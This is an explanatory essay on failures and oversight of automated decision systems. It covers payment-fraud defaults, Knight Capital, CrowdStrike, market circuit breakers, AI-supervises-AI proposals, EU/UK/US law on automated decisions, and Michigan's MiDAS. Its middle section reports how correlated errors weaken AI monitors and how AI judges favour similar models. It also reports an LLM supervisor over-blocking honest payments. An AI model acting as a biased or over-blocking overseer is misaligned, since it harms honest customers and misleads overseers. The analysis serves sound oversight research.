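If no model is available, the system needs a default. Many machines have an obvious one. A lift, for example, stops when its cable goes slack. A payment system has no obvious default, because approving a payment and declining it can both do harm.

The earlier cost calculation can help compare the defaults. As before, a false decline costs $10, and an extra check costs $1 and stops four fraudsters in five. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system without a score has to treat every payment as having that average risk. The table gives the average cost per payment for each default.

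| Loss if the payment is fraud | Approve | Extra check | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | $1.02 | $9.99 |
| $5,000 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $9.99 |
| $50,000 | $50.00 | $11.00 | $9.99 |

On these figures, the system should approve payments when the possible loss is up to about $1,250, ask for a check when it is up to about $45,000, and decline the rest. But refusing an honest customer's $50,000 purchase would in practice cost far more than $10, so a company would do better to hold such a payment and phone the customer.

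During a short failure, approving small payments by default costs much less than declining them. At 1,000 payments a second and $100 each, approving everything for an hour costs about $360,000 in fraud, while declining everything costs about $36 million. But fraudsters may notice that the model is down, or even overload it on purpose. If fraud rose above about 1.2% of payments, the extra check would be cheaper than approving automatically, even for $100 payments. The default therefore needs its own limits, such as a cap on how much each card can spend while the model is down.

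Tan and colleagues describe a narrower default in SR-Fraud, their system at Coinbase, in which a language model re-examines payments. If the model's answer is unreadable, the system allows the payment, so these failures can't increase refusals unnoticed. This is reasonable because another system has already approved those payments.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading has dealt with fast failures for longer than most industries. Its programs mostly follow fixed rules that people wrote, not patterns learned from data, so they are hard to oversee because they are fast rather than opaque. The best-documented failure is Knight Capital's, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings.

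Knight's router split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and never retested the rest.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August. The code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, staff installed the code on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

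At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

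Senior staff at Knight saw unwanted shares building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At the average pace of this buildup, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart.

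Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old code then started running on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of the failure. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

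Knight had used both staged release and rollback. But the staged release tested little, because the orders that carried the signal only began on 1 August, when the exchange's new program started. The rollback restored the old code without removing the signal that activated it. A company has to test its rollbacks as carefully as its releases.

The SEC said that a second technician's check could have prevented the failure. It also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, which would have taken only simple arithmetic, and for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved strangely. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it fixed only that problem and didn't review its other controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought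 under its market access rule.

### What trading rules require

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that keep orders from reaching the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, are clearly the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule doesn't mention kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and stop new ones, but US exchanges have offered them since Knight's failure.

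EU rules are more specific. Since January 2018, the trading law MiFID II has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. They must cap the price, value and number of their orders, and limit how many times a program can repeat a trade before a person must re-enable it. Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Before releasing a new algorithm, a firm must also limit how much the algorithm can trade and on how many markets.

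These controls stop one firm's mistake, but many programs can also cause trouble by reacting to each other. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator focused on a large investor's program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader for placing large orders he never meant to carry out.

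The recovery came after an automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange. During the crash, some shares had traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The US responded by introducing price bands for individual shares. Most large companies' shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate rules pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and close it for the day at 20%.

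### Whether pauses calm a market

A pause gives people time to check whether a fall has a real cause, and gives buyers time to arrive. But traders who expect a pause may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether prices move faster as they near a limit. In 2003 David Cho and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the upper daily limit, with weaker evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. In 2007 David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such effect in Spain, where hitting a limit triggers a short auction. The results may differ because traders fear a short auction less than being unable to trade at the limit price for the rest of the day.

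The best-known warning comes from China's stock market in January 2016. New rules paused trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market reopened after the first pause, fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes and closed less than half an hour after the day's trading began. The authorities suspended the rules that evening. Because the limits were only two points apart, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so quickly, before the market closed.

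Pauses can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, US markets had 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. A fund is hard to price correctly when some of the shares it holds aren't trading.

The US market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020, and an industry working group later concluded that it had worked as intended. But nobody knows how those days would have gone without it. Short pauses seem most useful when prices fall because of a faulty program or a brief lack of buyers, as in 2010, and less useful when investors have a good reason to sell, because a pause doesn't remove that reason.

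### One update on millions of machines

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike showed how quickly one automatic change can spread. Its software runs deep inside Windows computers and regularly receives new instructions for spotting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*, or an average of over 100,000 a minute. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments.

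CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed the computer. The program that checked updates before release missed the mismatch because it was also set up for 21.

Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, which helped persuade the company that the new one was safe. They weren't fair tests, because all four accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the software never had to read that item. Even if they had been fair, four successes would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in two.

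CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It didn't apply either practice to the rapid updates, which it treated as data rather than code. It has since started releasing them in stages too, with a waiting period between stages, and given customers more control over when they arrive.

Rollback works only if the system can still receive the correction. Withdrawing the update protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. Many of the others couldn't start properly, so somebody had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the machines to be back online.

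### The proposal that AI supervise AI

A counter can stop a flood of errors, but it can't stop one bad decision that looks normal. Some people therefore propose using a second AI system to watch the first. SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) argues that human review can at best explain a machine-speed failure after the damage is done. Emre Kazim, who wrote it, urges executives to invest in such tools. He is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI.

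In Kazim's plan, people set the rules and decide when a system must halt, and an independent AI monitors it. He also wants every action to be logged and reversible. Knight's failure supports his point about speed, but a simple counter would have been enough in that case. A company also can't always reverse an action, as Knight found with its trades.

The larger question is how independent the second system can be. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of harmful cases, and r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, r is 0. If both checkers always miss the same cases, r is 1. The share that both miss is:

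**p² + r × p × (1 − p)**

The first term is what both would miss by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. At r = 1, the total is p² + p − p², which is just p, so the second checker adds nothing. If each checker misses 10%:

| Correlation (r) | Missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
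| 1 | 10% | 0% |

### How similar models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

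That 60% isn't r, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched jobs, and the researchers compared the ratings with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This may be too high, since an odd rating by the person would make both models look wrong in the same direction.

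Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the Qwen model).

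These studies tested models that are now old, but a newer study supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap. But all 15 models got 1.6% of the questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 1 question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

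Nobody seems to have published r for two fraud models checking the same payments. It could well be high, because models at one company usually learn from the same labels, which mark the same unreported frauds as honest. A second model is more likely to catch the first one's mistakes if it uses different evidence, such as records of the recipient's account.

### A second look at approved payments

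SR-Fraud is a practical test of AI supervision in payments. Tan and colleagues gave a language model 16,140 payments that Coinbase's other systems had approved, 813 of which turned out to be fraudulent. The model reads each payment alongside up to 15 of the customer's earlier ones and gives it a risk level from 1 to 5. The system normally blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Once a week, another AI agent studies past mistakes and suggests new rules for borderline cases. An ordinary program tests the suggestions against known outcomes and accepts only those that pass.

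The fair comparison for SR-Fraud is with a conventional model that the company retrains every month, with both systems blocking 982 payments each. SR-Fraud's recall was 3.7 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.8 to 10.4, so the difference could be due to chance. On the coordinated attack of 206 frauds, its recall was about 24 points higher. Neither system had labels from the attack, but the language model could detect that the payments didn't fit the customers' histories. This suggests that it makes different mistakes from a conventional model when fraud is new, though the evidence comes from a single attack.

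The researchers publish recall only as differences between systems, but those differences and the number of payments each system blocked imply that SR-Fraud caught about 44% of the frauds in the sample. More than half of the frauds that the first systems missed therefore got past SR-Fraud too. SR-Fraud took about 1.5 seconds per payment on average, six times the limit for Ant's whole process, so it could review only payments that can wait.

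The supervisor can also fail badly. When the researchers gave the language model the wrong customer's history, it blocked 60.6% of payments, compared with 4.5% when the history was correct. In another version, the AI wrote its own lessons each week and used them untested. That version blocked 15% to 41% of payments, depending on the language model, although only about 5% were fraudulent. A company using an AI supervisor would therefore need a counter to limit how much the supervisor can block. The company should also release changes to the supervisor in stages, since newer versions of the same commercial language models did worse on this test than older ones.

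## What the law requires for automated decisions

Suppose a woman in Vienna tries to buy a €400 plane ticket. Her bank's software gives the payment a high risk score and refuses it. When she tries again, the software freezes her account. Her rent is due in two days. She wants the bank to explain why this happened, have a person review her case, and give her access to her money.

A bank customer's quickest rights come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). A bank that refuses a payment must tell her, give the reasons if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. The bank may block her card if it suspects fraud, but it must normally tell her why before or immediately after blocking it. It must unblock or replace the card once the reason for the block no longer exists.

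Under PSD2, a bank can keep its reasons from a customer if revealing them would compromise security or break another law. If it has reported her to the authorities for suspected money laundering, it must not tell her about the report. PSD2 also doesn't require the bank to have a person examine her case.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with automation directly. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a "similarly significant" way. An organisation may still make such a decision in three situations:

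- The decision is necessary for a contract between the organisation and the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable protections.
- The person has given explicit consent.

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can demand that a person intervene, and she can give her side of the story and contest the decision. If the bank relies on a law, that law has to contain the protections.

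Recital 71 of the GDPR names the monitoring and prevention of fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Recitals explain the GDPR's articles but aren't binding by themselves, so the bank still has to find such a law. EU rules already require payment companies to monitor transactions for fraud, but it is debatable whether a duty to monitor also authorises software to freeze an account on its own.

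The contract exception fits a refused payment better. The customer expects her card to work at once, and nobody could judge the payment in a quarter of a second. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use this exception even when a person could have made the decision.

Under the present wording, the bank's argument gets weaker over time. It may need software to freeze an account at two in the morning, but by the next afternoon an employee could have phoned the customer. Article 22 can therefore allow decisions made at machine speed if a person reviews them soon afterwards, although that person may not judge the case any better than the machine.

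### When a score is itself the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described in general terms how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision, so Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA.

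The Court disagreed. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA. Calculating the score is therefore an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

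Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company has to comply even if no customer objects. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the woman had not yet won, because the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in her case and whether an exception applied.

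The ruling could matter for card networks, which send banks a risk score as advice. If banks refused 95 of every 100 payments above a certain score, the network's legal position would be much like SCHUFA's. The relevant decision would probably be the bank's if banks combined the score with their own models and refused only 40. The Court didn't set a percentage of refusals at which the score itself becomes the decision.

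A decision may still fall under Article 22 if an employee approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their review was more than symbolic. A bank that has an employee spend only a few seconds on each frozen account could face the same objection.

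### Whether a refused payment is serious enough

The GDPR doesn't define a "similarly significant" effect. In guidance from 2018, the European data protection authorities suggested asking whether a decision strongly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

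Most refused card payments probably fall short of this threshold. If the woman in Vienna can buy the ticket with another card, she has lost a few minutes. But if it was her only card and the last seat on a flight to her father's funeral, the effect is serious, and the software cannot detect that. To be sure of complying, a bank would have to offer human review to everyone whose payment it refuses.

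Article 22 is harder to apply to frequent small refusals, because it covers "a decision" rather than a pattern. If the model refuses one group's legitimate payments ten times as often as other people's, someone in that group may suffer a good deal over a year, even though no single refusal has a large effect on her.

The frozen account is a much clearer case. She can't pay her rent or buy food, and the freeze may last for weeks, so a court would very likely find the effect significant. The CJEU does not seem to have ruled on either situation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a later CJEU case arose after a phone company refused a customer a contract worth only €10 a month. That case was mainly about what the customer could learn, so it only weakly supports a low threshold.

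### What the bank has to explain

The phone company had refused the customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She didn't understand why, since her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had neither given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires for automated decisions, nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

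The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided in February 2025, requires an organization that makes an automated decision about someone to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to that person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of their data the organization used and how. Providing a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might help.

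For the blocked plane ticket, the bank might explain that the new phone and the foreign seller together raised the risk, and that the payment would have gone through from the customer's old phone. Both the customer and a thief could act on this explanation. To give it, the bank has to test how the model made the decision, for example by running the payment through the model again with one fact changed. A list of plausible reasons that the model didn't use would not describe the principles actually applied.

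Companies often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. According to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, the 2025 ruling requires them to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

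A bank may have a stronger argument against disclosure than Dun & Bradstreet had, because the bank can say that it would help criminals and not just competitors. The GDPR lets national law restrict access to information where necessary to prevent crime.

The customer has a right to learn about the logic behind the decision only if the decision meets the Article 22 test. If the refused payment is too minor to meet it, she can still ask for a copy of her personal data and have mistakes corrected, which may be enough if the bank has recorded her three-year-old phone as new. But the bank normally has a month to answer, so the correction may come too late for her rent, which is due in two days.

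### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists most of these, including systems used in hiring, education, policing and credit scoring.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement focuses too much on the maker, because design and working conditions also cause the bias.

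Article 14 doesn't normally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, a person who monitors the system and has a working stop button may be enough.

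Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that affects them is based on a system listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | Usually not covered, unless the person's part is only symbolic or the score largely determines the result | Covered |
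| Effect on the customer | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who has to explain | Whoever made the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The organisation that used the system |
| Fraud detection | Covered if the effect is serious enough | Mostly not covered |

### The exception for fraud detection

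Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. As reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, it leaves out systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpreted this exception as covering only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. A typical example is a tool that looks for forged identity cards or income statements in loan applications. The exception still applies if a lender later uses the tool's output to judge creditworthiness, so a false fraud alarm could contribute to a refused loan without making the tool high-risk.

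The woman's card payment probably falls outside point 5(b) even without the exception. The Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations, whereas a model that looks for stolen cards estimates whether the person paying is the cardholder. Lawmakers would therefore have to add ordinary card-fraud models to the list to bring them under the high-risk rules, not just delete the exception. The exception matters more for a model that predicts which customers will buy something and then falsely dispute the payment, because that comes close to predicting their willingness to pay.

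If the bank froze her account because it suspected money laundering, the fraud exception would not apply. But the Commission considers systems that detect money laundering outside point 5(b) anyway, unless they also assess creditworthiness. Life and health insurance have no equivalent fraud exception, as William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out, so a system that prices health insurance remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud.

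Adding a person doesn't change a system's classification. Under the draft, classification depends only on the maker's intended purpose for the system, and human oversight is a duty that applies once a system is classed as high-risk. The AI Act exempts some minor tasks, such as sorting documents for an official, and a person's role can help show that a task is minor. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The AI Act is therefore harder to avoid than Article 22 of the GDPR, which a company can avoid by having a person make a real decision.

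The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 20 November that the Commission had not adopted a final version. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, writes that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of 2026. Even the final text will not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it, but only the CJEU can settle what the AI Act means.

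### Should fraud detection be exempt?

The best argument for the fraud detection exception is that explanations help criminals evade detection, whereas a borrower with too much debt can use an explanation to improve her finances. Fraud detection also protects customers, and extra paperwork could delay model updates.

Supporters can also point to the GDPR, which still applies, and to payment law, which requires firms to monitor transactions and report fraud. From July 2027, a new EU anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human involvement when a company uses automation to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer will also be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, unless the company has reported a suspicion to the authorities.

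One argument against the exception is that these systems also stop innocent people. At the error rates assumed earlier for Stripe's filter, most of the payments it blocked were legitimate. The Commission's own draft counts bank accounts and payment services as essential services when access to them depends on a credit check. Losing an account because of a mistaken fraud alarm does just as much harm as losing it because of a credit check. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that people must always have a right to meaningful explanations of AI decisions that affect them individually.

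AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, raises a related problem with the exemption for minor tasks. Companies assess for themselves whether it applies, and once a system leaves the high-risk class, nobody has to explain it under Article 86. A company could similarly describe a system as mainly for fraud detection when it also helps decide who gets credit. The draft tries to prevent this by looking at the system's main purpose, but a risk score doesn't show what it was for.

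The exception goes further than the argument about criminals requires. High-risk duties also cover testing, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, none of which involves telling criminals the reasons for a decision. Speed isn't a good reason to drop Article 14 either, because it allows people to supervise a system without approving each payment. Article 86 already permits other laws to limit explanations. Lawmakers could have used that to protect sensitive details while requiring companies to test how often their systems stop honest customers. This would add costs, especially for small companies, but the present rule gives up more protection than it needs to.

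### When the AI Act's duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
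| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use when the duties begin have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that. A lender could launch a credit model in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years, though Legal 500 warns that a later redesign would bring it under them. It may be hard to tell whether weekly retraining has changed a model's design or only its parameters.

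It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the AI Act from the duties that the EU postponed, and the new regulation doesn't list it among them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. Anyone who asks for an explanation before then should expect a dispute over whether the right applies yet.

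### Rules about results instead of reasoning

EU payment law also has a rule that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model. A payment provider can skip strong customer authentication, the two-part identity check, for an online payment it considers low-risk, but only if the provider's measured fraud rate is low enough. A 2018 EU regulation sets the maximum rates, which are lower for larger payments.

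| Largest payment without the extra check | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider's fraud rate is the value of its fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all its online payments of the same type. A provider with a card-fraud rate of 0.05% can skip the check for payments up to €250, so it would still have to check the €400 plane ticket. It must also analyse each payment as it happens, and may not skip the check if it finds warning signs such as unusual spending, malicious software or an abnormal location.

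If the rate goes above the limit, the provider must tell its regulator. If it stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until the rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. Auditors examine the method and the reported rates every year, and at least every third year they must come from outside the company.

This gives the provider a direct reason to measure its fraud and improve its model. Extra checks make some customers give up, so a provider with less fraud can offer an easier checkout and win more business. Regulators don't have to decide whether a scorecard or a network with billions of parameters works better.

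But the fraud rate doesn't include honest payments that the provider refuses. Suppose a provider handles €10 million of online card payments in a quarter, of which €7,000 is fraud. Its rate is 0.07%, too high for the €250 level. If it makes its model stricter and refuses another €1,200 of fraud and €60,000 of honest purchases, its rate falls to about 0.058% and it qualifies.

A small provider's rate can also depend on luck. If it handles only €1 million in a quarter, €600 of fraud puts it at the 0.06% limit, so one expensive stolen-card purchase could take it over. Waiting for a second bad quarter reduces the effect of luck. Late disputes make a provider look safer than it is. A regulator could improve the rule by also requiring providers to estimate false declines by releasing a random sample of blocked payments.

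The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a new Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The regulation would strengthen the duty to monitor payments, help providers share information about fraud, and give customers access to human support, not just a chatbot. It would also change who bears some fraud losses. But companies get a long transition period after it enters into force, so the present fraud-rate levels still apply.

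### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22 prohibited companies from making significant decisions about people by machine unless a contract required it, a law authorised it or the customer had consented. The new articles generally allow such decisions, with safeguards, but keep stricter limits on those that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity.

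The safeguards are similar to those in the EU. The bank must tell her about the decision, let her respond, provide human intervention if she asks and let her contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. A decision may therefore still fall under the rules if a reviewer only confirms the software's score.

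The reform created a simpler legal basis for using personal data for certain recognised purposes, including preventing crime, but a company can't use it for a significant decision made solely by machine. A bank that freezes accounts automatically therefore needs another basis, such as its ordinary legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the customer's interests.

The woman may notice little difference between London and Vienna, because either bank would have to let a person review her case if the freeze significantly affected her. The difference is greater for the bank, which doesn't need to find an exception first in London. That makes it easier to automate decisions that people have time to make, and puts more of the burden on customers to know about the safeguards and use them.

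### Credit notices and model risk in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to human review of an automated decision. Its most specific rules concern credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application normally has to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the reasons have to be specific and relate to the factors the lender actually used, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

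This right is stronger than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies whether a person or a machine refused the loan. A lender that can't identify the reasons for a model's decision can't comply by saying that the model is complicated. But the right would not help the woman with her plane ticket, because the same regulation generally doesn't require a notice when a company refuses to authorise a card payment at the point of sale. If a company refuses someone because of a report from a credit agency, another federal law requires it to name the agency, so that the person can check the report and dispute mistakes.

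US bank supervisors also look at the models themselves. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer from a wrong or misused model. The agencies asked banks to keep a list of their models, test them before and during use, compare predictions with results, and have people who didn't build a model challenge it.

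In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with revised guidance, which keeps the main ideas but gives banks more freedom to match the work to the risk. The new guidance is not binding and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It still covers an ordinary fraud model that calculates a risk score, but would not cover a bank's use of a language model to re-examine payments, as Coinbase tested.

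The guidance could help the customer indirectly, because independent testing may reveal that a bank's model refuses too many honest people. But its purpose is to protect banks from their own models, and a false decline harms the bank much less than it may harm her. The guidance gives her no right to see the test results or to have a person reopen her account.

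## Who is responsible and who pays when the machine is wrong

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system to accuse people of benefit fraud without a human check. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment claims and cost $47 million. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a state report described it as designed to work "without human intervention".

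A federal appeals court described MiDAS's fixed rules in 2019, relying on the claimants' allegations. If an employer's records didn't match what a claimant had reported, the system sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to reply. If she didn't reply, it recorded a finding of fraud. Many people had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and no longer checked the online account where the questionnaire arrived. The state could then demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times that amount, and take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

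Fraud requires an intent to deceive. A mismatch doesn't prove intent, because the employer may have made a mistake or the claimant may have misread a form. The system treated the claimant's silence as evidence of intent.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found 93% of the accusations wrong. According to Government Technology, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period without human checks. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases reviewed that year, so almost half of the accusations were wrong even with staff involved. Staff may have received different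 kinds of cases, so this rate isn't exactly comparable with the 93%.

Precision was about 7% for the cases the computer decided alone, close to the 6% estimated earlier for Ant International's payment system. But a customer stopped by Ant's system may only have to enter a code, whereas Michigan demanded thousands of dollars.

Michigan didn't need a machine to make these decisions. Spending two hours on each of the 53,633 cases would have taken about 107,000 hours, or 22 months of work for about 33 employees. The computer could have found the mismatches, and the employees could have decided whom to accuse.

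### How long redress took in Michigan

Accused people could appeal, and Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. But poor notices had kept people from appealing in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that state auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better.

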